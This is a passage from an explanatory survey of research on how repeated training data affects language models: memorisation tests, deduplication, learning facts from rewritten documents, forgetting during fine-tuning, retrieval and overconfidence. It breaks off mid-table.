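Later, in *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on a single mathematics problem improved reasoning in other subjects more than training on datasets of thousands of problems did. The base model still has to succeed sometimes, because if every attempt in a group fails, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows in an artificial task that the outcome depends on how many groups are likely to contain a success with the new behaviour. When that number is near the threshold for learning the behaviour, the outcome is a matter of chance, so a single run can mislead. Developers can estimate the number before training by sampling the base model's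 answers.

### Other cases where repetition fails

Fine-tuning repeatedly on solutions that skip steps can make a model perform worse. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on long chains of arithmetic and tested them on longer chains. Some training solutions combined two operations in one step but wrote both out, while others omitted one of the two. Going from 1 to 64 epochs on 6,000 examples improved results with the first kind and worsened them with the second. When steps are missing, memorising the answers may be easier for the model than working out those steps.

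Repetition can also make a skill fragile, which tests right after training do not reveal. Sheikh trained his three mathematics models for one more epoch on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The drilled model fell from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the once-trained and fresh-solution models stayed at about 95%. In a harsher test, with 20 steps at three times the learning rate, the drilled model fell to 59.3% and the others again lost nothing. The fresh-solution model had seen the same few problems just as often, so the damage came from repeating the texts rather than from having few problems. The direction was the same in repeated runs, but the size of the loss varied almost fivefold.

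The model still had the ability it seemed to have lost. Five steps of training on new solutions restored nearly all of it, and so did 20 steps on examples that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics.

The risk depends on how the later training is done. Sheikh trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed, and then continued training the same adapter. Merging it into the model and starting a new one prevented the loss in the ordinary epoch of instructions, but not in the harsher test. Mixing 6.25% of the original solutions into the later training also helped. For a skill the model already has, it is safer to use a new solution to each problem on every pass if a teacher can supply several, and doing so did not reduce accuracy in these mathematics runs.

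## How repetition leads to word-for-word memorisation

Repeating the same solutions left Sheikh's drilled model with a fragile skill. Heavy repetition can also cause a model to memorise its training texts, which it may then reproduce word for word. Researchers test for this memorisation in several ways, which can give different results for the same model.

### Tests for memorisation

The completion test gives a model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the exact words that followed. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it when given the k tokens that preceded it in the training data. In their test, the model always chooses the most likely next token, and 50 tokens in a row must match. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024)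 uses a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation, so percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

This test misses text that the model would complete from a longer prompt. On a sample with many duplicated sequences, Carlini and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of them when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. The test also misses a passage if a single token differs, and it wrongly counts text as memorised when any good model could complete it, such as a run of numbers.

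The loss test compares a model's loss on training passages with its loss on similar unseen ones. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that a random training passage has a lower loss than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. This test detects weaker traces than the completion test. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text containing passages that were each inserted a randomly chosen number of times (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). For Wikipedia passages, the loss test detected one model's training text at 4 copies, but exact completion detected it only at 16. However, a low loss does not mean that anyone could extract the text. The test also fails if the two sets of passages differ in some other way. An earlier benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's cutoff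 date, and other researchers found that the dates alone could separate them.

Researchers can tell memorisation from good guessing by comparing a model with one that never saw the passage. Carlini and colleagues took prompts from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and gave them to GPT-2 and a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The GPT-Neo model completed 40% of the sequences. GPT-2, which had trained on other text, completed about 6%, mostly number series and common phrases. A strict version of this test for individual passages requires hundreds or thousands of training runs. The comparison can also mislead if the baseline model has never seen text of the same kind. Hubble models trained on invented biographies had a lower loss even on biographies left out of training, because they had learned the template.

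### How recitation grows with the number of copies

Carlini and colleagues grouped sequences by how often they occurred in GPT-Neo's training data, from 2 to 900 times. The share the models could complete rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points.

Heavily copied text often differs from other text, which makes these counts hard to interpret. In another family of models, Carlini and colleagues found that text with around 140 copies was memorised more than text with 159 to 196 copies, because the first group was mostly blank space. Exact counts also leave out near-copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in the same training data had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed.

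Later experimenters therefore inserted the copies themselves. For *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) divided 33,720 excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, into 12 groups that were equally hard to predict. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens of mostly web text, in which each excerpt appeared between 1 and 128 times. At ten random places in each excerpt, they then gave the model 100 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 32. This probability reached their threshold of 0.1% at only about 1% of the places. Memorisation took more than a few exposures, and its growth then slowed in line with the logarithmic pattern.

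Recitation was far more extensive when Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, prompted larger models from the very beginning of a passage. They trained on 83 billion tokens, including groups of 500 Gutenberg passages of 8,192 tokens each, and used the first 50 tokens as the prompt:

| Copies | Longest exact continuation, 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion | Passages the largest model recited at that length |
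|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None | 50 tokens | 2 of 500 |
| 16 | 50 tokens | 500 | 5,000 | 2 of 500 |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens | 7,000 | 8,000 | 46 of 500 |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens | 7,000 | 8,000 | 131 of 500 |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens | 8,000 | 8,000 | 248 of 500 |

After training on 128 copies, the largest model could reproduce half of the passages verbatim for 8,000 tokens, or around 6,000 words. The long continuations from the smaller models are exceptions, and each figure for them is based on only one to four passages. With fewer than eight copies, no model reproduced more than 50 tokens.

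Hubble reports a similar effect of model size on the loss test. After training on 500 billion tokens, the model with 8 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.73 on book passages it had seen 16 times. The model with 1 billion parameters needed 64 copies to reach the same value. For passages seen only once, the AUC was close to chance for both models.

These results suggest that four passes over a corpus would rarely make a model of this size reproduce, word for word, long passages that occur only once in it. The risk is higher for larger models and for text that already appears many times on the web.

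### Length, position and timing

Longer passages are harder for a model to recite because the probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To reach the 0.1% threshold of von Arx and Dieudonné, a model must give each of 32 tokens a probability of about 81% on average (the geometric mean). This average rises to 87% for 50 tokens and nearly 99% for 500. A single improbable token can therefore put a passage below the threshold even if the model gives all the other tokens a high probability.

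Recall also depends on where a passage sits in the context window, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues found that recall dropped sharply when the prompt began a little way into the window instead of at its start. Longer prompts recovered part of the loss, but at the start of the window, small models recited best from short prompts. Von Arx and Dieudonné also found much more memorisation at the beginning of excerpts than at random places, which helps to explain the low overall rate they measured. Placing sensitive text deeper in the window during training made it harder to extract, with no loss of general performance.

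Changing the training task changes how memorisation grows with repetition but doesn't prevent it. Von Arx and Dieudonné trained a second model to fill in the middle of passages, choosing a new gap on each exposure. Across all groups, this model had 2,230 extractable places, compared with 3,279 for the model trained the ordinary way. But after 128 exposures, the fill-in model had more extractable places than the ordinary one.

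A model can also forget text it has memorised. In one set of Hubble runs, Wei and colleagues inserted all the copies during a single quarter of training. Memorisation rose while the copies were arriving, peaked and then faded. The final model had not memorised the copies if they came in the first quarter, but if they came in the last, it had memorised more than a model that saw them throughout training.

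Adding fresh text weakens memorisation even when the copies are spread over the whole training run. Wei and colleagues put the same passages, with the same numbers of copies, into runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies in the longer run than in the shorter one. They recommend placing sensitive data early in training and diluting it with more text.

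When a small repeated source is part of a large general mix, a developer can help limit memorisation by diluting the source with fresh text and keeping it out of the end of training. Neither measure helps much when the developer repeats a whole corpus because no other text is available. There is no fresh text to dilute it with, and every passage appears again in the final pass.

### How much a near-copy counts

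Copies need not be exact. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, continued training four existing models on text that contained artificial 100-token sequences and altered versions of them. They measured how well the loss test could detect the original, then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. The results below are for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters:

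| Altered version | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| Order changed for 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced contributed more to memorisation than one exact copy. Paraphrases contributed little, although they kept the meaning, and those that shared more word sequences with the original contributed more. This kind of memorisation seems to depend mainly on the tokens. The models tested were small and had already been pretrained, so larger models trained from scratch might retain more of the meaning.

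### Memorisation without overfitting

A model can memorise passages while its held-out loss is still falling, because a few memorised pages hardly affect the average and the model keeps learning general patterns from the rest of its training data.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found that a small model memorised repeated stories while it was still improving on unseen ones. They trained it on 20,000 short stories shown once each and 100 others shown 128 times each. Its loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero while its loss on unseen stories was also falling. It also did better on unseen stories than a model trained without the repeated ones.

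Memorisation can also increase without improving accuracy on unseen questions. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) kept the data fixed and changed the training objective to reward more confident predictions. From the weakest to the strongest setting of this reward, accuracy rose by 3 to 38 percentage points on test questions included in the training data, but stayed about the same on held-out questions. They did not vary the number of repeats, so this is evidence about memorisation in general, not about repetition.

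A developer who stops training when held-out loss is lowest may already have a model that recites training text word for word. Regularisation does not always prevent this either. In Shin and Kim's experiments, random token replacement limited the rise in held-out loss but increased recitation.

### Feldman's argument for memorising rare cases

Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), a theoretical paper about classification, that some memorisation may be necessary for good generalisation. He counts a training example as memorised if the learner is much more likely to label it correctly when it is in the training set than when it is not. This applies the comparison with a model that never saw the example to a label instead of a passage.

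Suppose the data consist of a few common kinds of case and many rare ones. A training set of 10,000 examples might include 2,000 kinds that appear exactly once, so that a single example is the only evidence about the right label for each. If each of these kinds makes up about one in 10,000 future cases, together they account for a fifth of all future cases. A learner that ignores these examples and gets those kinds wrong adds 20 percentage points to its error rate. Some of the examples will be mistakes or oddities that never recur, but the learner has no way to distinguish them from the rest, so fitting them all gives the lowest expected error.

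The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- *Rare kinds make up a large share of all cases.* If most single examples were oddities, fitting them would gain almost nothing.
- *One kind says little about another.* If a general rule covered the rare kinds, the learner could work out their labels without having seen them.
- *A single label is usually right.* In the earlier one-hot regression, reports were noisy, and the best learner moved only part of the way towards a single report.

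In experiments on image classifiers, Feldman and Zhang (2020) found that memorising training images improved accuracy on similar test images. Applied to language, the argument supports remembering rare facts, but does not show that a model has to recite the paragraphs containing them. It also does not establish how many training passes are needed. Large models rarely memorise a passage from one exposure, so they may need repetition to fit rare cases at all, but repetition also makes recitation more likely.

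### Removing duplicates

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, is the most common precaution. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that duplicates in web collections follow a power law, with a small part of the text recurring a very large number of times. Removing these repeats should therefore prevent much of the recitation.

Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on a web collection before and after deduplication. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original collection, removing repeated strings of 50 tokens reduced the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. The benefit disappeared for sequences with more than about 100 copies, probably because the deduplication software had missed some of their near-copies.

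Near-copies are common even in cleaned data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token collection whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched a twentieth of the collection for altered versions. From this sample, they estimated that the full collection held an average of about 3,000 altered copies of each sequence within 10 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details. Removing every exact match of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. A stricter rule would remove more of them, but it would also remove useful text from the middle of documents.

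Deduplication doesn't suit a developer who repeats a source on purpose, because it removes the benefit of the extra passes along with the risk of memorisation.

### Confining recitation to separate neurons

Another option is to repeat the text and remove the memorised passages after training. Removal is difficult when the passages are ordinary prose. Ghosal and colleagues tried to find and switch off the neurons that stored memorised passages. This harmed the model's general ability more when the passages were natural stories than when they were random strings of tokens, probably because the model stores natural text with the same features it uses to understand language. Wei and colleagues tested three other removal methods on passages that their largest model had seen 256 times. All three also damaged similar passages that the model was supposed to keep.

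*Memorization Sinks* prepares during training for the removal. In the main experiment, 70% of the neurons in certain layers were active for every document, and the other 30% formed a pool of "sinks". Each document's identifier switched on the same 30% of the pool every time that document came up. After training, Ghosal and colleagues removed the whole pool.

The method relies on interference between documents. In ordinary training, a model partly forgets a passage's details while training on other text, then relearns them at the next repeat, and this can happen anywhere in the network. A document's sink neurons are active less often, so other documents overwrite them less. The details build up there, so the shared neurons learn less about that passage from later repeats. Every document trains the shared neurons, so they still learn patterns that occur in many documents.

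With the sinks removed, the small model predicted unseen stories about as well as an ordinarily trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap between loss on repeated text and loss on unseen text. In the setting where repetition helped most clearly, the method also kept that benefit, giving a lower loss on unseen stories than training on deduplicated data.

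The method reduces memorisation without eliminating it. The researchers did not test it against people deliberately trying to extract text, and the larger models trained on only 1 or 2 billion tokens. The method also requires all copies of a document to share an identifier. It tolerated errors in 10% of the identifiers but worked much less well when 50% were wrong. Near-copies could cause such errors if the software fails to detect them and gives them different identifiers.

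### Private data, copyright and leaked test questions

Personal details can leak even when the model cannot reproduce the whole document. Wei and colleagues inserted biographies of invented people into the training data and asked the models to pick a missing detail from a list of 10 to 15 candidates. With 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always chose correctly when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the name. The models could often reproduce email addresses from little context, but not a long identification number from the name alone.

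Rewording the repeated text does little to stop a model from memorising its details. When each copy was a different paraphrase, the model still picked the right detail 89% of the time when shown the rest of the biography, compared with 100% for exact copies. When given only the name, the larger model revealed more after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies. Paraphrasing may make a model less able to recite the text while making the facts easier to retrieve.

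The choice of test can decide whether a model counts as having memorised a book, which matters for copyright. A passage may affect the model's loss when the training data contains four copies, but the model may not complete it exactly until there are 16, and then only if the prompt starts in the right place. A failed attempt to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored it. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still uncertain whether US law allows training on protected works, and that rulings could depend on how much a model memorises.

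Models need the fewest copies to memorise leaked test questions. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from standard tests, with their answers, into the training data. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on three of the tests. The models generally did no better on other questions from the same tests. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, they did worse on leaked questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen. Training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, left accuracy on the original questions at the level of guessing.

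These models were small, but Qwen can complete competition problems word for word, which suggests that leaks also affect widely used models. Developers can check for leaks by rewording the questions or changing their format, which should lower any score that depends on memorised wording.

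## Learning facts from a few documents

A model that has memorised a leaked test question may fail when someone rewords it, and the same can happen with any fact in its training text. A model can complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" just by continuing a familiar string, but to answer "Which city was Lincoln born in?" it has to recall the birthplace from the name, without the original sentence as a cue. Developers who want a model to learn the contents of a few documents need it to recall facts in this way, but repeating the documents word for word mostly trains it to continue their text.

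### Recitation without usable knowledge

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether models can answer questions about facts they have seen only in documents. They invented 100,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography of each, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models on these biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then asked about the other half, whom the models had seen only in the biographies.

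Trained on one fixed biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each detail in the text with more than 99% accuracy but answered only 9.7% of the questions. More than half of their correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name in the text. A model with 682 million parameters did no better, even after 1,350 passes.

Varying the biographies changed the result completely:

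| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, always the same | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

The training settings were the same throughout, so the improvement came from variety rather than longer training. Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording.

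To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to identify each detail from a model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on a single fixed biography of each person, the classifiers did little better than chance at identifying the employer until just before it appeared in the text. The model had learned to produce the employer after a particular birth date, town and university, and a question that gives only the name lacks those cues. When the model had trained on five reworded and reordered biographies of each person, the classifiers could identify nearly all the details as soon as the model had processed the name.

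Fine-tuning could not repair knowledge the model had stored in the wrong form, but two changes to pretraining helped. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Adding varied biographies for some people also improved answers about people with only one, so a developer may not need to rewrite every document.

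### Invented events in realistic documents

Template biographies are much simpler than ordinary documents. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, used more natural text. They had GPT-4o invent events, write a structured list of facts about each, and turn the lists into news articles, blog posts, encyclopaedia entries, social media feeds and corporate documents. GPT-4o also wrote questions, and the researchers tested models only on those it could not answer without the document. They continued training Llama and Gemma models on a mix of 5% invented documents and 95% web text.

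The models learned least from the fact lists, although the lists look like the easiest material to learn from. Models trained on the lists memorised them almost completely but improved less on multiple-choice questions than models trained on the prose documents. The format may not be the only reason. There were far fewer lists than documents, so a fixed 5% share meant repeating the lists much more often.

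Concentrated repetition seems to be harmful in itself. When invented documents made up half or all of the training text, the models memorised them word for word from the start and never got better at predicting unseen documents. When invented documents made up 5%, the models did get better at this, but the improvement stopped within the first few passes.

Accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training as on questions about events they had included. Part of the improvement must therefore have come from learning what GPT-4o's inventions tend to be like, which makes the right option easier to guess. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this stylistic memorisation. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned the facts in a set of documents also needs to test it, as a control, on questions about similar documents that were not used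 in training.

### Repeating a document or rewriting it

The developers of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared repetition and rewriting on a much larger scale. In Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), they took an early version of the model and continued training it on Wikipedia text in three ways, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

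| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

If the rewrites were about as long as the originals, all three runs used about the same number of tokens. Ten different versions beat ten identical copies by 5.2 percentage points, but repeating a single rewritten version ten times produced 3.6 points of that gain. More of the benefit may therefore come from rewriting the text in a form that suits the model than from variety. The differences are small enough that the experiment is worth repeating.

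Rewording alone may not be enough for a very small collection. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. They tested it on 4,609 four-option questions without access to the texts. The original model got 39.5% right, probably helped by general knowledge and reasoning. Training on the raw texts lowered its score, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes and the amount of general text mixed in. Paraphrases worked better, but each additional batch helped less. The researchers stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases, about 29 times the length of the source.

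Their own method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write about how pairs and groups of three are related, with the document in its prompt. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens, 350 times the length of the source, and training the smaller model on them for two passes raised its accuracy to 56.2%. At equal amounts of generated text, EntiGraph did better than paraphrasing. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the documents, so the smaller model cannot simply have copied what GPT-4 already knew.

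Generated text can state things that the source only implies, though it adds no new evidence about the world. If one sentence links A to B and another links B to C, a language model trained on the source may learn both links without learning how A relates to C. Yang and colleagues built a mathematical model of this, in which a language model learns only the links a text states, and generated text adds a link wherever the source contains a chain. If the source directly links 3% of the possible pairs among 100 entities, chains connect roughly 88% of the pairs, the most that can be learned from generated text. In the mathematical model, accuracy rises quickly at first as generated text is added, then more slowly, and finally levels off. The measured accuracy followed a similar curve but had not levelled off at 455 million tokens.

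The difference also showed in summaries the models wrote from memory. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the raw texts added false claims and hardly any important true ones. The EntiGraph model added many true claims and only a few false ones.

Paraphrasing helps only in some set-ups. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), results improved over about 20 exposures to the same text, then levelled off and later fell sharply. Paraphrases prevented the fall in models with at least 7 billion parameters, but made results slightly worse at 1 billion. Large batches also prevented the fall, and combining them with paraphrases brought no further gain. For learning facts, paraphrases helped the larger models when batches were small, but gave no consistent benefit with batches of 1,024.

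Batch size could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Allen-Zhu and Li saw large gains from paraphrases with batches of 96, while another team, using batches of 2,048, found that paraphrases made factual learning worse. Batch size cannot be the only cause, because Allen-Zhu and Li got their gains with models of 124 million parameters. Those models trained only on biographies, for hundreds of passes, which probably made repeating the same wording unusually harmful.

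### Errors that rewriting can introduce

A language model that rewrites a document may add something false, and a model trained on the rewrite can then learn the error along with the facts. The risk is especially high with EntiGraph because its prompts request a relationship between two things whether or not the document describes one. Yang and colleagues, who used one of the strongest models then available, read a few of the books, checked some of the generated text against them and found no factual errors. They expect errors to be more likely with difficult material such as research papers.

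Rewriting can also lose information. Models tend to shorten long texts, so the Kimi Team split documents into short segments, rewrote each with the preceding text as context, and joined the results. They then compared the overall meaning of every rewritten passage with its source. This check can still miss a changed date or a dropped "not", and training on several rewrites that share a mistake will reinforce it. The team lists factual errors, invented content and unintended toxicity as unsolved problems. After the trial with ten versions, they rewrote each of their other large collections at most twice.

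A third drawback of machine-rewritten text is narrower language. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested mixes with 10% to 90% rewritten text. All of the mixes beat training without rewritten text, and the best results came at 60% to 80%. The mixes still needed the original web pages to preserve common-sense reasoning and linguistic variety.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

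Many developers try a simpler way to add knowledge, which is to fine-tune a model on questions and answers that contain the new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects a model's recall of facts it already knows. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different prompts and sampled many answers. If none was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the model on facts that were in none of the sets.

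The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them made little difference. By 50 epochs the model had learned them all and had become worse at answering other questions. Across all the runs, accuracy on the test followed

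accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · known − 8.3 · unknown

where "known" and "unknown" are the examples of each kind that the model has fitted, as shares of the whole set. In a set that is half unknown, fitting every unknown example should cost about 4.2 points. The measured fall between the best epoch and the last was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage was greatest when every example was unknown. On questions that the model had answered reliably before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

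Stopping early or filtering out unknown facts avoids most of this, but neither teaches the model anything new. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8%, and further training did not lower it. But the model answered only 58.7% of questions at the best stopping point, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for ordinary fine-tuning. It made fewer errors partly by withholding some correct answers. The study tested only one model.

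### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Later experiments on three other models confirm the damage and suggest a way to avoid most of it. For *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They measured accuracy on other facts each model had known beforehand. The smallest model's accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when the training set contained only known facts.

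| What the researchers trained | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, on known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| All parameters, on known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only, on both | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only, on both | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, on both, with self-distillation | about 93% or more | about 91% |

A transformer's feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers prevented most forgetting because the model hardly learned any new facts. This suits developers who want to teach a format or style and don't need to add knowledge.

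Self-distillation is for developers who do want to add facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, which taught it the question format, and kept a frozen copy as a "teacher". They then trained the model on both known and new facts with the loss

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the ordinary prediction error. L_distill measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets the weight of this penalty (1 in these experiments). The first term makes the correct new answer more likely, while the second limits other changes in the model's predictions. Forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2. Penalties on changes to the parameters worked much less well, leaving accuracy on held-out facts between 78% and 84%.

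Both remedies also worked on ordinary instruction data, in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Self-distillation did not reduce the quality of the model's answers, as judged by another model, but attention-only training lost some of the improvement from fine-tuning.

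### Why new facts displace old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that a model trained on facts it does not know learns a general habit of giving unsupported answers. Kaplan and colleagues found that the names in the new facts matter more. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. The model learned both sets completely. After a million new facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with realistic names and by at most 4 points with codes. Names that were part realistic and part code caused an intermediate drop.

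Their explanation is that a model stores facts about similar names in overlapping ways. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan slightly towards Greece, in proportion to how similarly it represents the two names. These shifts add up, and the facts the model holds least firmly change first. This would make training on new facts about familiar-sounding people, places or products riskier than training on the same number of facts about unfamiliar codes.

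A habit of guessing may still contribute. In the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from fine-tuning, though by less than half as much. Kaplan and colleagues' tests with invented names covered only places and their countries, so they could not show whether accuracy also fell on other kinds of question.

False confidence can begin before fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies, rewording each one every time it appeared. The models first learned general patterns, such as how common each birthplace is. Accuracy on individuals then stayed near zero for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before the models learned who was born where. At the same point, they began to give confident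 wrong answers about people they had never seen. They were less confident about these people than about those in the training data, so their confidence still partly distinguished the two groups.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned these models on new people, the models lost much of what they knew about the old ones in the first few hundred steps and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple network without attention showed the same forgetting. This supports Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the damage occurs mainly in the feed-forward layers.

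Repetition helped during pretraining. Starting with facts about a small group of people, and adding the rest later, shortened the period without progress and left the models with more knowledge at the end. As in the arithmetic tasks, the repeated examples seem to have helped the models develop a general mechanism sooner, here one for looking up facts by name.

### Supplying documents at answer time

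A developer can also leave the model unchanged and give it the documents when someone asks a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared this with training on the same 265 articles and books:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 39.5% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
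| Original, with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Trained on EntiGraph text, with retrieval | 62.6% |

Training achieved 80% of the gain from retrieval, and combining the two worked best. Retrieval was easy, however, because every question named the article and its author. The search returned at least one passage from the right article for 99.6% of questions. Retrieval will fail more often when a question doesn't indicate which document contains the answer, and knowledge stored in the model may then be more useful.

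A model can still answer incorrectly after a successful search. GPT-4 answered 86.1% of the questions correctly when given the whole document. The passages given to Llama may have left out necessary information, but much of the difference between the two models probably comes from how well each uses text in its prompt.

Retrieval is the better first choice for a small collection that is easy to search. It avoids the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause, and a developer can correct a document without retraining the model. In this test, adding training to retrieval gained only 2.2 points and required 455 million tokens of generated text. Training becomes more attractive when people ask a great many questions about the same texts, because with retrieval the model has to process the passages again for every question.

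## How repetition affects a model's confidence

Repeating a document in training can teach a model the claims in it, but it adds no evidence that those claims are true. If a model becomes surer of a claim each time it trains on the same page, it will become overconfident, and people who use its confidence to decide which answers to check will check too few.

### The same patients, counted ten times

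Suppose a doctor gives a new treatment to four patients and three recover. The doctor starts from a uniform prior, which treats every recovery rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given new evidence, then weights each possible rate r in proportion to r³ · (1 − r). The probability that the true rate exceeds one half is then 81%.

Now suppose a faulty database lists every patient ten times. The same calculation uses r³⁰ · (1 − r)¹⁰, and the chance rises to 99.9%:

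| Times each patient counts | Best estimate of the recovery rate | Chance that the rate exceeds one half | 95% range for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 81% | 28% to 95% |
| 2 | 70% | 91% | 40% to 93% |
| 4 | 72% | 97.5% | 50% to 90% |
| 10 | 74% | 99.9% | 60% to 86% |

The doctor's best estimate of the recovery rate changes only a little, but the doctor becomes almost certain that most patients recover, even though the evidence comes from only four people. A doctor who knew the extra records were copies would stay 81% confident that most patients recover, because a copy always matches its original and so adds no evidence.

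Training for several epochs affects a model differently from how counting the same evidence several times affects Bayes' calculation, because gradient training does not carry out that calculation. It resembles repeated counting because, as Komatsuzaki described it, it is roughly equivalent to one pass over a shuffled dataset containing several copies of every example.

### Why gradient training is not Bayesian updating

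The Bayesian calculation assigns a probability to every possible recovery rate, and each new record narrows the range of likely rates. Ordinary training keeps a single value for each parameter, without calculating how certain that value is, and adjusts it to reduce the average loss. Copying every record ten times does not change the average, so the value that minimizes it stays the same. A model whose only parameter is the recovery rate would settle on 75%, whether it made a hundred passes over the data or a million.

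The danger is that a model with enough parameters to tell the patients apart can lower its training loss by becoming nearly certain of each outcome, as in the earlier logistic regression. Aitchison (2024) makes the same point about any sufficiently flexible network in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*.

How certain such a model becomes depends on when training stops. Take again a question to which the right answer is yes four times in five, where the only training example says yes. A model with one parameter for this question, a starting probability of 50% and a learning rate of 1 would give these probabilities of yes:

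| Passes | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
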